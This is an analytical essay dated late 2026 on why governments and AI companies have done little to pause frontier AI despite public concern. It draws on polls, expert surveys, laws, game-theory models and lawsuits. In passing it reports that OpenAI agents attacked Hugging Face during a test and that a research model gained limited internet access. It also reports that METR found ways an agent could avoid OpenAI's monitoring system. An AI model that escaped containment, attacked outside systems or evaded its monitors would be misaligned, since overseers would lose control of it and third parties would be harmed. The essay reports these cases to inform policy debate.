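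People in that survey could name as many issues as they liked. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), voters had to pick just one, and about four in ten chose the economy and about three in ten the state of democracy. That left roughly 30 percent for everything else, including health care, the war and AI. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84 percent of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) also puts the economy among the top issues at Gallup, along with health care and the Iran war.

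Data centre construction seems to be the AI issue that has come closest to moving votes. According to EconoTimes, Gallup found that 30 percent of registered voters considered it extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47 percent for the situation in Iran. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72 percent opposed an AI data centre in their own community. Residents can oppose one for many reasons, including noise and electricity bills. If they block enough data centres, they could slow AI development even if they never considered the risk of losing control of AI.

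Voters who care about AI have no obvious party to choose. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### What AI researchers think

In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues conducted the largest survey of expert opinion on these risks, questioning 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

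The two averages differ because a minority gave very high numbers. If seven researchers in ten said 5 percent and the other three said 42 percent, the median would be 5 percent and the mean about 16 percent. Quoting the mean as what "the average researcher" believes is therefore misleading, but quoting only the median hides how alarmed some researchers are.

Grace and colleagues randomly gave other researchers a different version, which asked about the same outcome if it were caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10 percent. This is inconsistent with the 5 percent answer, because failing to control AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to that outcome. The researchers seem to have made the same mistake as the forecasters whom Tversky and Kahneman asked about Poland. Expertise in AI evidently does not prevent this mistake, and differences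 of a few percentage points in such surveys should not carry much weight.

About 15 percent of the researchers Grace and colleagues invited took their survey, and people with strong views may have been more willing to answer. Even so, the survey is good evidence that serious worry extends beyond campaigners and company leaders, since between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Most respondents wanted more work on safety, but they were divided over whether slower progress would be better for humanity.

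Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a newer and much smaller survey, asked 111 AI experts about reasons as well as numbers. Of these, 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, an idea central to much of the argument for worry, though others may have understood the idea without knowing its name. The least concerned experts knew the least about such ideas. Learning the argument may make people worry, but people who already worry may also be more likely to read about it.

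Both surveys are older than the events of 2026. They cannot tell us how many researchers changed their minds after the July incidents.

### Laws in force

No government has ordered a general pause, and the companies have not agreed on one. They have taken smaller steps, some much more binding than others.

| Measure | Kind | Position in early December 2026 | Does it slow frontier development? |
|---|---|---|---|
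| European Union's AI Act | Binding law | Rules for general-purpose models in force | Only if a regulator acts against a model |
| California's frontier AI law | Binding law | In force | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitment | First deadline on 31 December | No |
| OpenAI's two pauses | Company action | Over | Yes, briefly and at one company |
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Company action | Under way | No |
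| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposal | Not passed | Yes, if it became law |
| Lawsuit by Public Citizen and others | Request to a court | At an early stage | Yes, if the plaintiffs won |

The European Union has the strongest binding rules. Since August 2025, its AI Act has presumed that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice explains how to comply and lists loss of control among the risks to assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

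The Act gave the European Commission the power to enforce these duties from August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, which would be €1.5 billion for a company that takes in €50 billion a year. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Together, these duties and powers come close to the "independent safety standards" that 86 percent of Americans polled by Quinnipiac said they wanted.

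The Act still falls far short of what the strictest campaigners ask. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban training runs a tenth as large as the ones that trigger Europe's extra duties. The Act's rules are also written for models that companies put on the European market, so they do much less to regulate a model that an American company is still testing on its own computers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of this kind.

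California's law, in force since January 2026, regulates some of what AI companies do internally. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and submit summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law also protects employees who warn of dangers. But the state can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that qualifies as large, and it cannot stop anyone from training a model.

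The people who signed the 2023 pause letter wanted a six-month halt, audits and regulation. Europe and, to a lesser extent, California have adopted some of the regulation they wanted. Congress has passed no comparable national law.

### Donald Trump and the White House accord

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. He resisted a slowdown because he thought China would gain an advantage. In an AP-NORC poll later that month, 31 percent approved of his handling of AI and 67 percent disapproved.

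On 29 September, Trump promised AI leaders that he would never stifle the technology and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with them. On 4 October he announced a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

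Trump's language changed a good deal in those two months. A president who thinks a danger is a hoax has no reason to manage it, so his later remarks at least give officials a basis for acting. His policy changed much less. He opposed a slowdown in September and binding rules in November, mentioning China both times.

The accord fits that position because companies take part voluntarily. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the White House announced the accord's first steps on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors should be in place.

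Amodei asked for outside auditors as part of the first step of his plan, and the accord extends the idea to companies that had not promised it. How much the audits achieve will depend on what the auditors may see and publish, and whether a company suffers any consequences if it fails. Neither of the December duties limits how fast a company may improve its models or provides the international tools for slowing automated AI research that company employees requested in July. Most promises about AI safety are hard for outsiders to check, but anyone can check on 1 January whether the six companies have hired their auditors.

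### What the companies have done themselves

OpenAI has paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, which Axios covered in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

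In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review and a safety case (an argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough) before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

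These were real pauses, much like the ones *Coordinated Pausing* proposed in 2023. They show that a leading company can stop its most important work at short notice when it wants to. But the proposal also called for other developers to halt related work, whereas OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when it was safe to continue. The September pause lasted 11 days, far less than the six-month minimum that the 2023 letter asked of every laboratory.

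Companies have done more to allow outside inspection. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, which publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

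Such access has already been useful. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI used to monitor its own agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. It also reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. METR's work improved OpenAI's safeguards within months, even though METR had no power to punish the company. But OpenAI could have ignored the findings, and it could end the arrangement.

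### A bill, a lawsuit and the United Nations

The strongest measures are all still proposals. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill combines the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2025 with the pause it asked for in 2023.

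The magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the ban would cover systems people already use. A ban on precursors has to cover systems less capable than superintelligence, or it would come too late, but the less capable the systems it covers, the more useful work it forbids. Casar has since named a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. Any bill the present Congress has not passed lapses in early January 2027, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December and again demanded a pause and a ban, but Trump could veto either one.

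Campaigners have also gone to court, where they do not need a majority in Congress. On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). As evidence, they cite statements by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity, a warning that critics dismissed as marketing. A win for the plaintiffs would bind the five companies more tightly than any accord, but it would not bind developers in China, and the judges would have to decide what counts as one of the most advanced models.

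A worldwide limit would need agreement between states, and some leaders have called for international rules at the United Nations. At the General Assembly in September 2025, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that global rules for AI in weapons were as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. That week more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. These were meant to cover loss of control over AI as well as its use by people. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

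The General Assembly had created a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments the month before. The panel can assess evidence but not make rules. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, no treaty on red lines is in force. The signatories of the 2023 statement wanted the risk of extinction from AI to rank with pandemics and nuclear war. Governments have negotiated treaties on both, including a pandemic agreement that World Health Organization members adopted in May 2025, but they have no treaty on keeping advanced AI under human control.

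## Explanations of the gap between concern and action

In early December 2026, the United States did not have the national AI safety standards that most Americans wanted or the pause that some wanted, even though the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown. People have offered at least five explanations, each with different predictions.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
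|---|---|
| Competition | Companies and states favour joint limits but make only cheap or brief concessions alone |
| Reasoned disagreement | Opponents of a pause think the risk is small or a pause is costly, and some change their minds when the evidence changes |
| Psychology | People accept the danger but do little about it, even when acting is easy |
| Politics and institutions | Popular measures stall, and voluntary steps come before laws |
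| Differing expectations | People who expect the fastest progress ask for limits first |

### Competition

On 8 September 2026, the day Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios reported that he added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Many people inside AI companies make the same argument about their competitors. The Next Web called their position "not hypocrisy but a trap", because they seem to believe in the danger but think that stopping alone would give the lead to the competitor least worried about it.

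As a small example of such a trap, suppose two companies or countries each choose whether to pause or race. Leaving risk aside, each gets 3 points if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. A catastrophe would take 20 points from each, whoever caused it, so a 2 percent risk lowers each one's expected score by 0.4.

| | Before risk | Low risk: 2% from one racer, 2.4% from two | High risk: 10% from one racer, 12% from two |
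|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races: result for the racer | 4 | 3.6 | 2 |
| One races: result for the other | 0 | −0.4 | −2 |
| Both race | 1 each | 0.52 each | −1.4 each |

When the risk is low, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does. A player who races gets 3.6 instead of 3 if the other pauses, and 0.52 instead of −0.4 if the other races. So both race and get 0.52 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each player is tempted to break a promise to pause because it would gain by doing so.

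When the risk is high, a player does better by pausing if the other pauses (a payoff of 3 instead of 2), but by racing if the other races (−1.4 instead of −2). The problem is now trust, because each player wants to keep a promise to pause as long as the other does, and should pause if it thinks there is more than a 37.5 percent chance that the other will. Only the players' belief about the risk has changed, and they are as hostile as before. But both must believe the risk is high. If one player thinks it is 2 percent, that player will race, and the other will race in response even if it thinks the risk is 10 percent.

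Bessent's two remarks fit different versions of the problem. In one, only staying ahead matters, so the United States should race whether or not China pauses. In the other, the United States can't pause because China won't, so the problem is trust, and the United States has a good reason to find out whether China would pause.

Companies within one country can stop racing more easily, because their government can change what they gain from it. In the low-risk case, a 1-point fine for racing would make pausing the better choice whatever the competitor did. Karpf likewise argues that regulation shapes market incentives and that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. Bessent's argument is therefore a reason not to restrict American companies while China is free to continue, but it doesn't show that competition between those companies is beyond anyone's control.

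If competition explains the gap, rivals should start with steps that require little sacrifice, and the United States and China have done so. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with China eight days after saying that the United States could not pause. In early October he criticised AI "alarmism" but called closer cooperation with China desirable (International Business Times, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*, 2026). By then, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed at the White House to set up a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release.

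*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that neither country promised to slow down. An alert system is useful to two rivals whether their problem is temptation or a lack of trust, so its creation doesn't show which problem these countries have.

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out more generally when a state would want to pause for selfish reasons. Two states choose between racing and pausing. The value of winning safely is 1, and four quantities determine what each state should do:

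- the capability gap, or how far one state is ahead
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- technological uncertainty, which makes the better-placed state less sure of winning
- the cost of losing control, which falls on both states and can be greater than the value of winning

A state that races gains speed but has a 15 percent chance of losing control of what it builds if it wins. Roussel and colleagues chose that figure on the basis of surveys of AI researchers. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds for the cost of losing control:

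| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Both race if the cost is below | Each pauses only if the other does | Both pause whatever the other does if the cost is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | 5.9 |

In the top row, two states will race if they think losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they have the trust problem, and above 8.9 each would pause even if its rival raced. More uncertainty lowers these thresholds because a sprint is less likely to decide who wins, and a smaller prize lowers them because there is less to gain.

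Now suppose one state has a large lead and would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice, with the other quantities as in the top row. The leader should then pause once the cost passes about 1.4, whatever its rival does, while the state behind should keep racing until the cost reaches about 3.6. Between those figures, the leader would do better by pausing even if it agreed with Bessent that its rival won't.

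This result depends on a generous definition of a pause. In the equations, a state that pauses can still build superintelligence and win, and if it does, the risk is zero. That describes slow and perfectly safe development better than it describes a ban. Under the Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition, nobody could win until scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. (Two of the paper's seven co-authors are affiliated with the institute.)

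Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. Their model has only two states, and each chooses once. More players would probably make a pause harder to sustain. Leaders also have to win elections, which can make a short-term gain more attractive than the national interest. A state in the model can't keep developing AI while spending more on safety, which is roughly the approach Amodei wants. In his November essay, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that developers can change the odds by how carefully they work.

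The paper also argues that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. Its evidence includes President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain the following month. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and called the fear of extinction a hoax in September 2026. The model's prediction depends on the beliefs of the people in power, which can change with an election.

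We can also use the top row to test governments' beliefs. A government would pause alone if it accepted the 15 percent figure and thought extinction was more than nine times as bad as winning is good. No government has done this, so either they think the risk is much lower or something outside the model matters more to them.

### The case against a pause

Perhaps the gap is smaller than it seems, because many people who oppose a pause have considered the danger and disagree about it. When a reporter asked Trump on 11 September whether he had any concerns about extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any," and said that he worried about not winning at AI (quoted in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026)). People who hold this view have no concern about extinction that they are failing to act on.

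Others take the risk seriously but think a pause would do too much harm, for example by delaying medical advances. In the September essay that calls for a slowdown, Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. To use invented figures, if AI would lead to treatments that save 10 million lives a year, and a six-month pause delayed them all by six months, the pause would result in 5 million deaths. With 8 billion people alive, it would still save more lives than were lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points.

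That is a low threshold for anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10 percent and that researchers would use the time well. But a pause that only postponed the danger would lead to 5 million deaths with no benefit, and one that gave the lead to a careless developer could make extinction more likely. People who agree on the size of the risk can therefore disagree about a pause.

The economic writer James Pethokoukis wrote for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, that a ban in the United States alone would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". As Roussel and colleagues recount, he pointed to Eddie Wu, head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan to develop superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a strong argument against a unilateral ban but a weaker one against an agreement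 that includes China, and Wu's announcement doesn't show whether the Chinese government would accept such an agreement.

A lead in AI could matter a great deal. In his June essay, Amodei imagines a country with 100 million AI "geniuses", of whom 10 million work on military strategy and 10 million on making drones. He thinks a state three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines from the Second World War. If he is right, losing the race would be disastrous for a democracy, but a rival would also have more reason to take risks, or even to attack, before the gap became that wide.

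Enforcing a pause could also concentrate power. Officials would have to inspect data centres and decide what research people may publish, and a government could abuse that authority. Aaron Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty to ban superintelligence, accept this danger in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They also accept that their plan would give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. They think racing is worse. It can also concentrate power in the company or state that wins.

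Reasoned disagreement explains the lack of a pause better than it explains the lack of safety standards. In a September poll for Politico, cited by SmarterArticles, 48 percent wanted to pause AI development and 31 percent wanted to carry on, but fewer chose a stop in a Quinnipiac poll that also offered a slowdown. The public is therefore divided over a halt, but a large majority supported independent safety standards. People who are optimistic about AI often want more oversight too. In surveys from 2024, the Pew Research Center (2025) found that AI experts were far more positive about the technology than the public, yet both groups worried that the government would regulate it too loosely.

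### Distance, numbness and waiting for others

SmarterArticles asks why people who say that AI may destroy humanity go on with their lives and use chatbots. On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in a protest organised by the campaign groups PauseAI and Pull the Plug. PauseAI called it the largest protest ever organised about AI safety. Psychologists have studied three habits of mind that might explain such low turnouts, though mostly in research on other dangers.

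One explanation is distance. According to Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory, people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. In a British survey published in 2012, Alexa Spence and colleagues found that people who saw climate change as closer to them, in time and in other ways, were generally more concerned about it. The survey can't show which caused the other. The Budapest interviews found students placing the danger from AI a century or more away, but didn't test whether a nearer date would make anyone act.

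Large numbers can also leave people numb. In a 1997 study, David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to judge aid that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. Participants valued the aid more when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied attitudes to human extinction in general, rather than extinction caused by AI. They asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most thought the difference between the first two was greater than the difference between the last two. More people saw extinction as uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term future it would prevent.

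People also look to others before they react. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. Of those who were alone, 75 percent reported it, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this experiment to AI in 2017, arguing that people were waiting for a signal that would make it socially acceptable to worry. But when Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in three countries, they found that at least one bystander stepped in about nine times out of ten.

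If people stay silent because they are waiting for others, they will speak up once respected figures do. Amodei's rivals endorsed his call for a slowdown within hours, which is consistent with this explanation. It is also consistent with competition as the explanation, since agreeing to slow down is safer when competitors agree too.

Low turnout at protests also has a simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on numbness or confusion about dates. One more marcher hardly changes the result, and everyone benefits from a safer world whether they marched or not, so many people leave protesting to others. The economist Mancur Olson described this problem in 1965.

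Within about two months of the September warnings, campaigners sued five companies and the White House obtained voluntary commitments, so SmarterArticles goes too far in writing that "nothing happened." Respondents to a March 2026 Gallup survey couldn't choose AI because it wasn't among the 16 domestic worries listed, yet the article also treats AI's absence from the list as a sign of indifference.

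Studies of how people respond to refugee camps and smoke make the three habits plausible causes of inaction on AI, but they can't show how much each habit contributes. Researchers could test the psychological explanation against the others by describing the same risk to every participant, varying only its date or how other people reacted to it, and offering an easy way to act, such as writing to a legislator.

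### Politics, money and slow legislatures

Voters care less about AI than about living costs and health care, so politicians risk little by ignoring it. A small group with a large stake can then have more influence than a majority with a mild preference. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a slowdown could hurt many people with pensions, not only the owners of AI companies.

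Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, says that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Bores has a stake in this dispute because Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million, named him as its first target. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the group in 2025.

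In February 2026, however, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation, and in June Amodei promised substantial financial backing for the company's proposal on mandatory testing. Lobbying against audits could help explain why companies now accept auditors under a voluntary accord while the binding standards the public prefers have stalled. But nobody has shown that lobbying decided the outcome, and Congress often fails to pass popular measures on other subjects too.

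Legislatures are also slow. Amodei says that Congress can take several years to act, and that in just four years AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the leading companies. In June he thought policymakers' first steps were already at least a year behind.

He also attributes some of the delay to the Collingridge dilemma, in which the dangers of a new technology are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He thinks a detailed law written in 2023 would probably have imposed useless requirements and missed the most important risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's voluntary rules, which are much easier to correct than a law.

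Company leaders and legislators have asked each other to act. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to build the means for a slowdown. In September a document from the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to "immediately establish" a pacing framework that they would negotiate together and outsiders could verify. It said this would not replace state, federal or international action, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for such action.

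### Verification

There is no agreed way to check whether a country has paused. Inspectors would have to tell training from ordinary use of a model without learning enough to copy the model. They would also have to find undeclared computers. Scher and colleagues address the second problem with their strict limit on undeclared chips, but no state has accepted that limit.

Even imperfect inspection would help in the two-player example. In the low-risk case, where each player is tempted to cheat, a player that keeps its promise gets 3. One that cheats gets 3.6 if nobody notices, but 0.52 if inspectors catch it early and the other player starts racing too. Once the chance of getting caught is above about 20 percent, cheating yields less on average than keeping the promise. Each player then wants to pause if the other does, so the remaining problem is whether they trust each other to pause.

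Real inspectors would need to do better than that if a cheater could gain a decisive lead before anyone responded. But imperfect verification could still be useful. No verification scheme exists partly because governments that saw no need for a pause had little reason to develop the tools for checking one.

### The antitrust suit

AI companies that agree to slow development may break antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly are limiting what customers get. *Coordinated Pausing* raised this concern in 2023 and described four forms of coordination: developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with one another to pause, all accept the tests of a single auditor, or are required by law to stop. The legal risk is clearest when competitors agree among themselves and lowest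 when the law requires the pause.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent subscribers across the country. They say subscribers would get less for their money if the companies slowed down, and are asking for three times their losses and a court order against the alleged agreement.

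The complaint relies on executives' public statements rather than leaked emails or secret witnesses, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Amodei had written that companies would need a narrow government waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief said that the company had already spent several weeks working with two rivals, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply as proof that they went ahead anyway.

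The plaintiffs in the suit don't claim the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, even says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

A good motive may not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that a private group could not decide that competition was too dangerous. But the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and executives can publicly praise the same essay without making one.

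Antitrust law explains why the companies want the government involved, but little else. It doesn't stop one company from pausing alone or Congress from passing a law, and it didn't stop the three companies from talking. It had little to do with the failure of the 2023 letter, which also asked governments to impose a moratorium. It could matter more from now on, because a company's lawyers may advise against the kind of joint commitment that its researchers want.

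### Different expectations of the future

People may also act differently because they expect different things from AI. In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of the staff who responded, compared with 39 percent of the public, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

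The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but differed about the future, including the future of their own jobs. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. The average estimate was 75 percent among staff and 28 percent among American workers.

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the two groups seem to reason in similar ways from different forecasts. If the same is true of loss of control, evidence that progress is fast should change more minds than a new argument about why fast progress is dangerous. This is a guess, because Sacher and colleagues asked about discoveries and jobs, not loss of control.

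Anthropic's staff may be better informed, since they work with models the public has not seen. They may also be too optimistic, because people who expect little from AI are unlikely to join an AI company. Either way, the difference fits the order of events in 2026, when people inside the companies asked for limits on frontier development before the government took up the idea. It fits their behaviour less well, since only about a tenth of Anthropic's staff signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and nearly all of them kept working there.

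### Which explanations fit 2026 best

Competition fits the companies' behaviour best. They endorsed joint limits, asked governments to bind their competitors, opened themselves to inspectors and paused alone only briefly. The lack of verification is part of the same explanation, because two rivals who would both prefer to pause can't trust each other if neither can check that the other has stopped. But competition doesn't explain why OpenAI left its reinforcement learning runs unmonitored until outsiders tested its system. Monitoring them would not have made OpenAI lose the race, so haste or carelessness is a better explanation.

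Reasoned disagreement about the risk is the second most important explanation overall, and the most important for the White House. Trump says he isn't worried about extinction, and his fear of losing to China would be enough to make him race. Disagreement also determines how hard the competition problem is. If two states both thought the risk was high, they would have trouble trusting each other to pause, but neither would be tempted to race ahead if the other did pause. Differing expectations are probably one cause of this disagreement, so they are more a part of this explanation than an alternative to it.

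Politics and institutions come third. They best explain why Americans lack national safety standards that a large majority supports, but they don't explain why the companies didn't stop voluntarily. Psychology, which comes last, may explain a good deal of ordinary people's inaction, but nobody has separated its effects on how people respond to AI from those of low salience or of leaving the work to others.

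Companies also responded faster to incidents than to letters. No laboratory paused after the 2023 letter. In July 2026 OpenAI endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, which Axios reported it had helped to word, but the endorsement did not commit it to slowing down. But OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after the July incidents, and OpenAI did so again after the September incident. Altman said the attack on Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

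An incident differs from a letter in several ways that could explain this. It can raise a company's estimate of the risk. It also makes clear who has to act, whereas laboratories that all receive the same letter can each wait for the others. And it usually exposes a specific fault, so the company knows what to fix and when it can resume. A two-week pause to repair a test environment costs a company far less than an open-ended one to solve alignment. After an incident, the company also has its reputation to protect and may face lawsuits.

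There were too few pauses to say which of these mattered most, and the contrast is not exact. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so the incident may have helped the letter. On 4 June, before the July incidents, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause when it disclosed how much of its code Claude was writing.

Governments responded less consistently. In April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. Axios reports that this prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. Yet Trump called the fear of extinction a hoax two months after the Hugging Face attack. Officials can see a hacking tool as a threat to banks and power stations without believing that AI could escape human control,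 so they may act only on the first danger.
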